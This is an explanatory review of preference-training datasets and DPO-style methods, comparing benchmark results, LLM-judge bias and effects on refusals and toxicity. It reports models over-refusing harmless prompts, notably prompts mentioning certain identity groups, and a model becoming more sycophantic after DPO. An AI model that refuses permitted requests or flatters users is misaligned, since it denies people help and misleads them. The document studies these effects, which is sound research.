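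Standard DPO on stored pairs is still used, but with pairs created specifically for it. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a method called delta learning, which pairs a good response with a much worse one. Its premise is that the gap between the two responses matters more than the quality of either, so DPO can still improve a model that no longer improves by imitating the good responses. This seems to conflict with the finding that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. Both might be true if chosen responses help mainly when they are better than what the model already writes.

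A dataset's effect can also change with the type of model, as it did with the Olmo 3 pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO on a version of these pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word. At first, training lowered the model's accuracy below that of the SFT model. The same recipe did not cause this drop in an ordinary model that uses all its parameters. The developers fixed the problem by switching off the mechanisms that balance work between the experts. Anyone comparing PPO and DPO on that model before the fix would have wrongly attributed the drop to the algorithm or the data.

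The choice of pairs within one DPO stage can also affect safety. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed with users sycophantically more than twice as often after DPO, and that later reinforcement learning didn't undo this. DPO on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than DPO on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

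Other developers have moved to online DPO. *Ministral 3* (2026) presents Mistral's models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each prompt, the current policy writes two responses, and a reward model estimates the probability that the first is better. Training uses that probability instead of a win or loss, so close comparisons have less influence. Mistral found that this produced significantly better models than SFT alone or standard DPO. Its reasoning models go through GRPO before online DPO.

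Online DPO can also correct faults that no stored pair contains. Some of these models got stuck repeating themselves, so the developers made any response with such a loop the rejected one in its pair. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) also describes using online DPO to avoid a mismatch between stored data and the policy, and reports that it cut endless responses to 3.8%.

Stored pairs remain attractive when generating new responses takes a lot of resources. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents, which may need many steps to produce one answer. It sampled several attempts at each task from the SFT model, used another model to score them, and paired the two best with the two worst. It then ran standard DPO on about 21,000 pairs, with no interaction during training. Because the pairs came from the model's own attempts, the data initially matched the policy closely.

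In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon trained a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, using GRPO with an existing reward model in the final stage. They chose GRPO over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own responses, but they didn't run DPO for comparison. They considered Chatbot Arena, HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF as sources, and used only the prompts for training, not the human labels.

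The dataset still affected the outcome. With HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse, which Chang and colleagues attribute to prompts that the reward model couldn't score reliably. With all the HH-RLHF prompts, coding and instruction-following got noticeably worse. They got good results only after removing HH-RLHF examples with missing or degenerate responses, which left 75,815 prompts. The final stage raised the model's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%.

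## Do rankings of datasets and newer methods carry over beyond UltraFeedback?

UltraFeedback came first in the widest comparison of open preference datasets, but its lead depends on what the tests measure, and a larger mixture overtook it in 2025. Most advantages of the methods proposed as improvements on DPO shrink or disappear when every method gets the same tuning.

### Fourteen datasets, one model

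Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model on each of 14 sets of preference pairs, two of them built from UltraFeedback in different ways. The table's last column averages only factuality, reasoning and coding, which a program can score without another language model.

| Dataset | Pairs | All six categories | Instruction-following | Program-scored categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
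| UltraFeedback (mean ratings) | 60,908 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 50.7 |
| UltraFeedback (overall score) | 60,908 | 60.3 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 59.2 | 47.8 | 48.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 58.1 | 45.4 | 48.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 58.0 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 57.8 | 44.6 | 47.4 |
| Capybara | 7,563 | 57.2 | 46.1 | 49.3 |
| Orca pairs | 12,859 | 57.2 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 47.8 |
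| PRM800K (mathematics) | 6,949 | 56.9 | 43.4 | 50.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 19,465 | 56.9 | 46.3 | 49.3 |
| None (SFT model) | – | 56.8 | 44.2 | 49.4 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 56.2 | 44.5 | 48.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 20,465 | 54.7 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | 34,269 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 47.9 |

Dataset size doesn't determine the ranking. The half-million pairs from SHP-2 add almost nothing to the SFT model's average score, while HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs add more than a point. The two Chatbot Arena datasets rank last because the models trained on them score low on safety.

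UltraFeedback beats HH-RLHF by 2.9 points on average, with leads of 7.4 points in instruction-following, 4.9 in reasoning and 3.7 in truthfulness. Two of the three instruction-following benchmarks are versions of AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges the responses. In the categories scored by a program, UltraFeedback does about as well as PRM800K and the 2023 Arena data, while HH-RLHF, Nectar and SHP-2 leave the model slightly worse than before. UltraFeedback is therefore the best of these datasets for a general chat assistant, but there is little reason to prefer it to PRM800K, a much smaller set of mathematics solutions, if only facts, reasoning and code matter.

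The ranking of datasets carries over from DPO to PPO. Ivison and colleagues trained on five of the datasets with each algorithm, cutting the larger ones to equal size, and the datasets ranked in the same order with both: UltraFeedback, Nectar, HH-RLHF, StackExchange, and Chatbot Arena.

They also trained on parts of UltraFeedback to find out why it works. Training on responses from only the strongest, mid-ranked or weakest of its 17 models gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so the quality of the models hardly mattered. The prompts mattered more. FLAN prompts gave the best truthfulness score, UltraChat prompts the best reasoning and ShareGPT prompts the best instruction-following, but no part of the dataset averaged above 58.9. Variety may explain UltraFeedback's success, although the full dataset is also almost three times as large as its largest part.

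### Five datasets, eight models

Djuhera and colleagues varied the dataset and the model while keeping the DPO settings fixed. Their 14 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction-following and code, and can be scored without a language model as judge. TuluDPO is the preference mixture from the Tülu 3 project. The ORPO dataset is a mixture that shares its name with a training method described below. UltraMix is the researchers' selection from the other five datasets.

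| Model | SFT | TuluDPO | ORPO data | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Code pairs | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 56.6 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Apertus-8B | 44.9 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 49.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.0 | 48.3 | 47.1 | 47.3 | 45.8 | 46.5 | 50.0 |
| SmolLM-3-3B | 46.6 | 50.9 | 45.7 | 49.6 | 46.5 | 45.9 | 52.0 |
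| Instella-3B | 43.5 | 45.6 | 43.7 | 44.9 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| SmolLM-2-1.7B | 34.0 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 36.6 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33.3 | 37.6 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 38.7 |

Among the original datasets, TuluDPO ranks first on every model. This only partly counts against UltraFeedback, because TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs and overlaps substantially with it. UltraFeedback ranks second on five models and the ORPO data on three. The ORPO data's rank depends heavily on the model, from second on Llama to last on SmolLM-3, where it lowers the average.

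UltraFeedback beats HelpSteer on all eight models, so this part of the earlier comparison's ranking replicates with new models and tests. The replication may be inexact, because Djuhera and colleagues cite the HelpSteer2-Preference paper for the data they call HelpSteer, whereas the earlier comparison used the original HelpSteer.

Results on single benchmarks are much less stable. The same one of the five original datasets was best for both Llama and Qwen on only seven of the 14 benchmarks, with a tie on one more. IFEval uses a program to check whether a response follows instructions such as a minimum length. UltraFeedback raised Qwen's IFEval score by 7.7 points but lowered Llama's by 0.9. The code pairs raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9% to 70.7%, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, by almost 10 points.

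To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues kept pairs with well-written prompts whose labels agreed with a separate reward model's scores. The scores agreed with the labels for only 70–80% of pairs in TuluDPO, the ORPO data, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The first version, with 170,000 pairs, beat TuluDPO by only 0.2 points on Llama and lost to it on two of the eight models. To address its weaknesses, the researchers added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs and 3,000 pairs for instruction-following and reasoning. The final version has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO and beats it by 1.1 to 2.5 points on every model. Since the researchers chose the additions after seeing scores on the same benchmarks, the advantage may be smaller on other tests.

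### What makes a pair useful

Training on every dataset is an expensive way to rank them. *DCRM* proposes a measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, that estimates a pair's usefulness before training. The study also groups datasets by who wrote the responses and how the labels were assigned:

- **Same source, judged pair by pair.** One model writes both responses and a reward model picks the better one.
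- **Different sources, judged pair by pair.** Two models or people write the responses. The usual version of UltraFeedback belongs here.
- **Different sources, fixed labels.** The response from the model with the better reputation is always the chosen one.

The experiment kept the same 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and varied everything else. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard after DPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

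| Source of responses and labels | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.6 / 8.9 | 14.2 / 10.9 |
| The model itself, judged | 22.4 / 16.7 | 22.8 / 18.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, judged | 15.9 / 11.6 | 24.6 / 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B, judged | 15.5 / 10.4 | 19.4 / 16.0 |
| Gemma and Mistral, judged | 14.1 / 10.6 | 20.0 / 13.6 |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 13.3 / 6.7 | 10.3 / 14.9 |

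The last two rows use the same responses, and their labels differ for only about 30% of the pairs. On AlpacaEval, that difference turned the smaller Llama's six-point gain into a four-point loss. Always choosing Gemma's response also taught the models Gemma's habits, such as its use of emojis.

The measure divides the improvement in a pair by everything that differs between its responses:

DCRM = ( σ(r_gap) − 0.5 ) / ( e + p + 1 )

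Here r_gap is the chosen response's reward score minus the rejected one's, e is the edit distance (the number of tokens that must change to turn one response into the other), and p is the difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. In the sourdough pair, the log-probabilities were −60 and −20, so p is 40. With an edit distance of 35 and a reward gap of 1, the measure is 0.231 / 76, or about 0.003. A second pair with the same reward gap but only 12 changed tokens and a log-probability difference of 5 would score 0.013, over four times as much, because it gives the model fewer irrelevant differences to learn from.

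Across the trained models, a dataset's average DCRM correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. DCRM is still a rough guide, since it accounts for about a third of the variation. For example, it did not predict that Gemma's responses would help the smaller Llama on AlpacaEval slightly more than Llama's own responses.

The measure predicts that DPO will help most when the trained model has written both responses and someone has judged each pair. SHP and StackExchange should therefore work poorly for DPO, because different people wrote the two responses and neither resembles the model's own text. SHP-2's weak result fits this prediction, but *DCRM* tested only UltraFeedback prompts, so nobody has checked it directly on human-written pairs.

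### Four successors to DPO

Other researchers have kept the stored pairs and changed DPO's loss. Let g be how much the chosen response's log-probability has risen since training began, minus the same change for the rejected response. The DPO loss for one pair is then −log σ(β · g), and three successors use

IPO: ( g − 1/(2β) )²

SimPO: −log σ( β · log π(y_c | x) / |y_c| − β · log π(y_r | x) / |y_r| − γ )

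ORPO: −log π(y_c | x) − λ · log σ( log odds(y_c) − log odds(y_r) )

IPO's fixed target for g is 1/(2β). In the sourdough example, A gained 4 and B lost 6, so g is 10. With β = 0.1, IPO's target is 5, so IPO would reduce g, while DPO would keep increasing it.

SimPO (simple preference optimization) drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length in tokens (|y|). Suppose response A has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −56, while response B has 12 tokens and a log-probability of −26. A's score is −1.4 per token and B's is about −2.2, so A ranks higher even though it is less probable as a whole. The margin γ sets how far the preferred response's score should exceed the rejected one's.

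ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines SFT and preference training in one stage. The first term of its loss trains the model to imitate the chosen response, and the second raises that response's odds, p/(1 − p), relative to the rejected one's. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs.

The papers that introduced IPO, KTO and ORPO tested them on different data. Azar and colleagues tested IPO on small artificial problems instead of a preference dataset. *KTO* (2024) reports that its method matches or beats methods that need paired preferences, mainly using a mixture of HH-RLHF, SHP and OpenAssistant, but concludes that no single loss is best everywhere. *ORPO* (2024) used HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and compared its method with DPO using a reward model as the judge.

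*SimPO* (2024) makes the broadest claim, that its method "consistently outperforms existing approaches across various training setups". The setups used different starting models and different sources of responses, but all took their prompts from UltraFeedback. In some, the model being trained wrote new responses and a reward model labelled them, so GPT-4's original labels were not used. A model described as "trained on UltraFeedback" can therefore have used only the dataset's prompts.

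Later papers have often adopted SimPO's setup, which keeps the comparison on the same prompts. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it to compare its method with eight others on UltraFeedback. The paper also uses HH-RLHF for a narrower test of how its adjustments to the KL penalty trade quality against divergence.

### The successors under equal tuning

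A new method can look better simply because its inventors tuned it more carefully than its rivals. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods with the same search over at least six values of β and four learning rates. The table shows win rates for summaries from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TL;DR, and Arena-Hard scores for an 8-billion-parameter one trained on UltraFeedback.

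| Method | TL;DR | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On TL;DR, with 500 test prompts, a win rate near 91% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so only ASFT stands out. On UltraFeedback, the margin is about two points, so SimPO's lead over DPO could be chance. The difference is clearer between the first four methods, which compare the two responses with each other, and the last four, which push the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately. If the kind of loss made no difference, the four methods that compare responses would have a 1 in 70 chance of taking the top four places.

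The same division appeared with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, but results were mixed when the 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on UltraFeedback. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the choice of loss may matter only when the task is neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Testing only on TL;DR would have shown no difference between the two kinds of loss.

The training procedure mattered more than the choice among the better methods. In an earlier experiment on UltraFeedback, ORPO scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval in its original one-stage form and 24.1 when the researchers ran SFT first and then used only the preference part of its loss. DPO scored 23.4, so its lead over the original ORPO came mostly from the training procedure.

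Newer methods show no clear advantage over DPO on other data either. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants on pairs that the model had generated for school mathematics problems, using five random seeds for each method. After correction for multiple comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO. ORPO came closest, at 4.1 points ahead. The only significant difference was for SimPO, which scored 11.5 points below DPO.

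With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO (83.9%), IPO (81.4%) and KTO (80.2%). Li didn't tune the settings for each method. SimPO ran with β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, so the chosen response needed a per-token lead of 5 to reach the margin. In the sourdough example, the lead was less than 1. *SimPO* reports that β = 10 worked better in some of its experiments, so the method's poor result on the smaller model may reflect the settings more than the method itself.

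ORPO's results vary even more on UltraFeedback itself. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods. On the 10-point MT-Bench, every method except ORPO stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model. ORPO lowered Llama-3.2-3B from 6.3 to 2.1 and Qwen3-4B from 7.4 to 5.4, but SmolLM-3B by only 0.1. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a Llama-3.2-3B model on UltraFeedback with a tuned, two-stage ORPO and saw no such drop, which suggests that the training recipe caused it.

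DPO's successors don't regain their advantage with a newer judge either. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reran several methods on UltraFeedback with GPT-4.1 as the judge. For one model, DPO scored higher than SimPO on three of five measures and higher than KTO on four. The order can still change with the dataset. In the comparison by Spangher and colleagues, IPO ranked very differently on TL;DR than on HH-RLHF. None of these comparisons of DPO's successors used human judges.

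### When the judge is related to the labeller

GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 or a later OpenAI model usually judges AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. A model trained on those labels may learn GPT-4's preferences and then score higher because the judge has similar ones.

Ivison and colleagues saw signs of this with PPO. With a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels, weakening the KL penalty raised scores on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered them on school mathematics. In a longer run, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving over three passes through the prompts. IFEval scores peaked halfway through the first pass and mathematics scores at the end of it, so using AlpacaEval 2 alone to decide when to stop would have meant training for too long.

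Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured the bias by exchanging judges. They trained one copy of a model with data from GPT-4o and another with data from Gemini, both using UltraFeedback prompts, and had GPT-4o and Gemini each compare the two copies. Their score is the amount by which a copy's win rate from its own data's source exceeds the average from both judges, as a share of that average:

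score = (own judge's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate

The score is averaged over the two copies. After SFT on the judge's own responses, it was 23.6%. At that score, a copy with an average win rate of 50% would win 61.8% of the time under the related judge and 38.2% under the other. After DPO, where GPT-4o and Gemini had supplied only the labels, the score was 5.2%, which would mean win rates of 52.6% and 47.4% for the same copy.

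The DPO result is closer to UltraFeedback's case and suggests that labels alone pass on a fairly small bias. However, UltraFeedback also contains some of GPT-4's own responses, and many SFT models have already learned from ChatGPT's text. Using a different judge from the same model family helps only partly. After SFT on data written by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was still 8.9% when GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced them as judges.

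A low score doesn't prove that a judge is fair. Scores were close to zero when GPT-4o and a Llama model took the two roles, but this could also happen if both models had the same preferences. Human labels provide a better check. Li and colleagues collected human judgements comparing responses from models related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna, with responses from other models. GPT-4 tended to err in favour of the related models, with an error rate 17.8 percentage points higher when people had preferred the other model's response. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

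The bias seems to come largely from style. Judges could not reliably recognise responses from models trained on their data, but when Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematics questions showed the least bias.

On program-scored benchmarks, UltraFeedback raised the average score of all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues trained, so its benefits do not come only from GPT-4 judging its own preferences. But program scoring can reward style too. In Li's mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with SFT lost 3.9 points for correct answers in the wrong format, and SimPO ranked first partly because its formatting was unusually tidy.

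## Does preference training change refusals the same way on every dataset?

Preference training can make a model refuse more requests or fewer, depending on the dataset and the starting model. Three older models refused 44–63% of unsafe prompts after DPO on all of HH-RLHF, but at most 1.4% after DPO on its helpful part alone. DPO on Chatbot Arena votes lowered another model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. In one experiment, DPO on pairs that favoured refusals cut a model's refusal rate by more than half.

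These results are hard to compare because researchers use the word "safety" for several different measurements.

### Refusals, over-refusals and toxic text

The first measurement is how often a model refuses harmful requests. The second is over-refusal, or how often it refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The third is how often it writes toxic text, such as abuse of an ethnic group. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on the first and third measurements but get the worst possible score on the second.

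Safety training often raises refusals and over-refusals together. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO raised the share of safe responses to WildChat prompts from 86.0% to 94.2%, but over-refusals also rose from about 8% to 19%. With a more standard way of selecting responses for the preference pairs, safety reached 100%, but the model refused up to 48% of harmless prompts.

XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. One safe prompt asks how to terminate a contract, and one unsafe prompt asks how to liquidate a group of people. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-4 decide which responses were refusals, then combined the results into a single F1 score:

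F1 = 2h / (h + s + 200)

Here h is the number of unsafe prompts the model refuses and s is the number of safe prompts it refuses. A model that refuses 150 unsafe prompts and no safe ones has an F1 of 85.7%, and so does a model that refuses all 200 unsafe prompts and 67 safe ones. Refusing all 450 prompts gives 61.5%. A change in F1 therefore doesn't show whether the model refuses more or less than before.

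SORRY-Bench, from 2024, contains only unsafe prompts, so it can't detect over-refusal. A judge model labels each response as a refusal or not. OR-Bench tests for over-refusal with harmless prompts that look toxic. To measure toxic text, Ivison and colleagues used ToxiGen, whose prompts are designed to elicit hateful statements about particular groups, and counted the toxic completions with a classifier.

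### What each dataset counts as harmless

A dataset can teach a model to refuse only if some of its pairs compare a refusal with another kind of response. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the preferences a dataset could measure, given how its responses differ, from those its labels show.

Among the main datasets, only PKU-SafeRLHF separately labels each response as safe or unsafe. HH-RLHF records only which of two responses is less harmful, so the "harmless" one can still be harmful. PKU-SafeRLHF's labels make it possible to find such pairs, but researchers use them differently. *DOG-DPO* (2026) treats whichever response the annotators judged safer as the chosen one, even if both are unsafe. *Suan* (2026) builds its pairs from the safe and unsafe labels, and for one training method it also records whether each response is safe. The choice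 matters because Xu and colleagues made DPO models safer on this dataset by removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe.

UltraFeedback and HelpSteer rate qualities other than harm, so harm can affect their labels only indirectly, for example if GPT-4 gives a dangerous answer a low score for helpfulness. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) trained reward models to predict an overall score from 1 to 10 on UltraFeedback, but the severity of harm from 0 to 3 on a safety dataset.

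To find out which preferences the labels reflect, Movva and colleagues turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other in each pair. A small neural network broke each difference down into a few recurring features, which a language model described in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

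| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 | 9% |

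HH-RLHF's annotators favoured refusing illegal requests, while Arena's voters disliked refusals more than almost anything else. Movva and colleagues warn that developers who mix such datasets may train on contradictory signals. Even within HH-RLHF, the labels penalize both compliance with illegal requests and evasive answers, so a model has to learn which prompts to refuse and which to answer directly.

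### What HH-RLHF's harmless examples contain

Few of the responses that crowdworkers preferred in HH-RLHF's harmless part are good refusals. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 400 conversations to develop three categories, then classified a random 10% of the harmless part, about 4,200 conversations. They looked only at the preferred responses.

| Category | What the chosen response does | Share |
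|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to understand, repeats the question, asks for more information or writes nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

In one pair, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder, and the crowdworker had to choose between two harmful responses. The chosen response suggests looking for a different homeless person, and the rejected one suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well.

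The prompts also vary in seriousness. The researchers grouped them into ten topics, such as theft, drugs, violence and racist language. One group contained irrelevant questions, such as what noises dinosaurs made. Other prompts were about rape or bombs. The dataset doesn't record how serious a prompt is, so training gives a silly question the same weight as a request for help with a violent crime.

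The researchers classified the conversations themselves, with only one person reading each. When two of them classified the same 400 conversations, their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their totals for each category were similar, although one researcher's published totals add up to 413 instead of 400. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but even if the share of acceptable responses were doubled, it would be below a quarter.

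Other safety datasets seem to contain fewer failures of understanding. The researchers trained a classifier on their labels and applied it to the harmless conversations in BeaverTails, where annotators had checked each answer against 14 categories of harm. The classifier marked 19% as unhelpful. The researchers also read the 58 harmlessness examples in a small BIG-bench benchmark and found 62% acceptable, 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful.

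### What models learned from HH-RLHF

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three base models that had no extensive safety training, so that any new refusals would come from HH-RLHF. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses and then ran DPO. They did this with the helpful part alone, the full dataset, and a version without the prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They sampled 25 responses to each XSTest prompt. Each cell gives the percentage of refusals, first for safe prompts and then for unsafe ones.

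| Model | Helpful part only | Full HH-RLHF | Without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 33.7 / 61.2 | 23.2 / 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16.0 / 44.2 | 17.2 / 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26.0 / 62.5 | 21.4 / 59.3 |

Training on the harmless data increased refusals of unsafe prompts in all three models, but it also increased over-refusals. GPT-2's results correspond to an F1 score of 60.2, slightly lower than it would get by refusing every prompt.

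Many of these refusals were not really decisions to decline. A response counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset apologized and said it didn't understand the question. The GPT-2 model gave a similar reply to a question about the *Terminator* films. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's responses after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part. This is expected from a dataset in which the most common "harmless" response was a failure to understand.

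Better refusals don't solve the problem by themselves. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) took toxic prompts from HH-RLHF, had GPT-4o write safe refusals, and used supervised fine-tuning to train newer models to imitate them. Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts but also rejected over 20% of harmless prompts that seemed toxic. These results don't show what DPO would do with the same refusals. The paper attributes the over-refusal to similarity between prompts, because each training step that makes a refusal more likely for one toxic prompt also makes it more likely for prompts that resemble it. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing remedies still do little to explain why models trained with correct safety labels reject harmless queries.

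### Refusals that depend on who the question is about

In HH-RLHF, "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpful part. A model could therefore learn to treat mentions of some groups as a sign of danger.

To test this, Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe XSTest prompts about discrimination, giving 1,250 safe prompts, and made 1,250 unsafe prompts the same way. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with the term "young" and 20% with "older". Since the prompts differed only in the term, the difficulty of the questions can't explain the gap.

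Removing the prompts with identity terms reduced over-refusals for almost every group. The filter removed only 6,724 of the 160,800 training pairs, about 4%, yet GPT-2's refusals of ordinary safe XSTest prompts fell by more than ten points. Its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, by twelve points, so the filtering may have just made the model less likely to refuse any prompt. Pythia's over-refusals rose slightly. The researchers didn't train on a version with a random 4% removed, which would have shown how much of the change came from the identity terms. They describe the filtered dataset as a test of their hypothesis and don't recommend it as an improvement.

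They also gave the models toxic sentence openings from the web, sampled 25 continuations of each, and measured how often at least one was toxic. For GPT-2, the rate was 54% after training on the helpful part of the dataset and 16% after training on all of it. For the other two models, it fell from 60–65% to 44–49%. A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how much toxic text it writes. GPT-2 and OPT refused almost the same share of unsafe prompts, but GPT-2's toxicity rate fell by 70% and OPT's by a third at most.

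The researchers also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite HH-RLHF's original paper. Fewer than half were about safety, and those that used the dataset often used it only to test a new training algorithm. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which many treated as an unavoidable result of making models safer. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that much of this trade-off comes from the dataset's vague definitions and poor responses. Their experiments support this for the apologies and the differences between groups. But models over-refused even after training on GPT-4o's well-written refusals, which suggests that better data would not remove the trade-off completely.

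### Safety scores after DPO on fourteen datasets

HH-RLHF's effect looks much smaller in the fourteen-dataset comparison by Ivison and colleagues. Their starting model, TÜLU 2 13B, already scored 91.8 for safety.

| Preference data | Safety score after DPO |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 93.1 |
| Nectar | 93.1 |
| StackExchange | 92.6 |
| HelpSteer | 92.5 |
| UltraFeedback (overall score) | 92.1 |
| UltraFeedback (mean ratings) | 91.9 |
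| PRM800K | 91.9 |
| None (starting model) | 91.8 |
| Capybara | 91.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 90.7 |
| Orca pairs | 90.5 |
| SHP-2 | 90.4 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 89.5 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | 58.1 |

Twelve of the fourteen datasets left the score within 2.3 points of where it started, and only the Arena data changed it a lot. Training on pairs about harm made little difference. The model trained on HH-RLHF, which has such pairs, scored barely higher than the one trained on StackExchange, which has no part devoted to harm.

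The safety score averages the share of ToxiGen completions that are not toxic and the XSTest F1. Ivison and colleagues don't report these two results separately for each dataset, but they give the starting model's F1 as 85.3. If that figure went into the average, 1.7% of the model's ToxiGen completions were toxic. After training on the 2024 Arena data, the sum of the two results had fallen by 67 points. If the whole fall was in XSTest, the F1 dropped to about 18, as it would if the model refused about 20 of the 200 unsafe prompts and no safe ones. If the whole fall was in ToxiGen, the toxic share rose to about 69%. Either explanation, or a mixture, fits the average, so the lower safety score doesn't establish that refusals fell.

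Ivison and colleagues report XSTest results separately for best-of-16 sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of 16 responses from the starting model. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback was 52.2% accurate on safety comparisons, barely better than chance, while one trained on a mixture that included HH-RLHF was 85.9% accurate. Yet the responses they picked had similar XSTest F1 scores, 84.6 and 86.2, both close to the starting model's 85.3. A likely reason is that the 16 responses to a prompt were usually all refusals or all answers, so the reward model's choice could rarely change whether the prompt was refused.

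### Do Arena voters like toxic answers or dislike refusals?

Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena's volunteers prefer toxic responses, but the volunteers may instead dislike refusals. A model trained on their votes would then learn to comply with requests, and would write hateful text when given ToxiGen's prompts for it. Both halves of the safety score could fall even if no volunteer liked toxic text.

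*EvalTree* (2025) appears to support the first explanation. It used a moderation tool to find Arena comparisons with one toxic and one non-toxic response. Voters preferred the toxic response in 50.9% of them and the non-toxic one in 28.0%, and the rest were ties. However, the non-toxic response was often a refusal, so we can't tell from these votes whether people preferred toxicity or disliked refusals.

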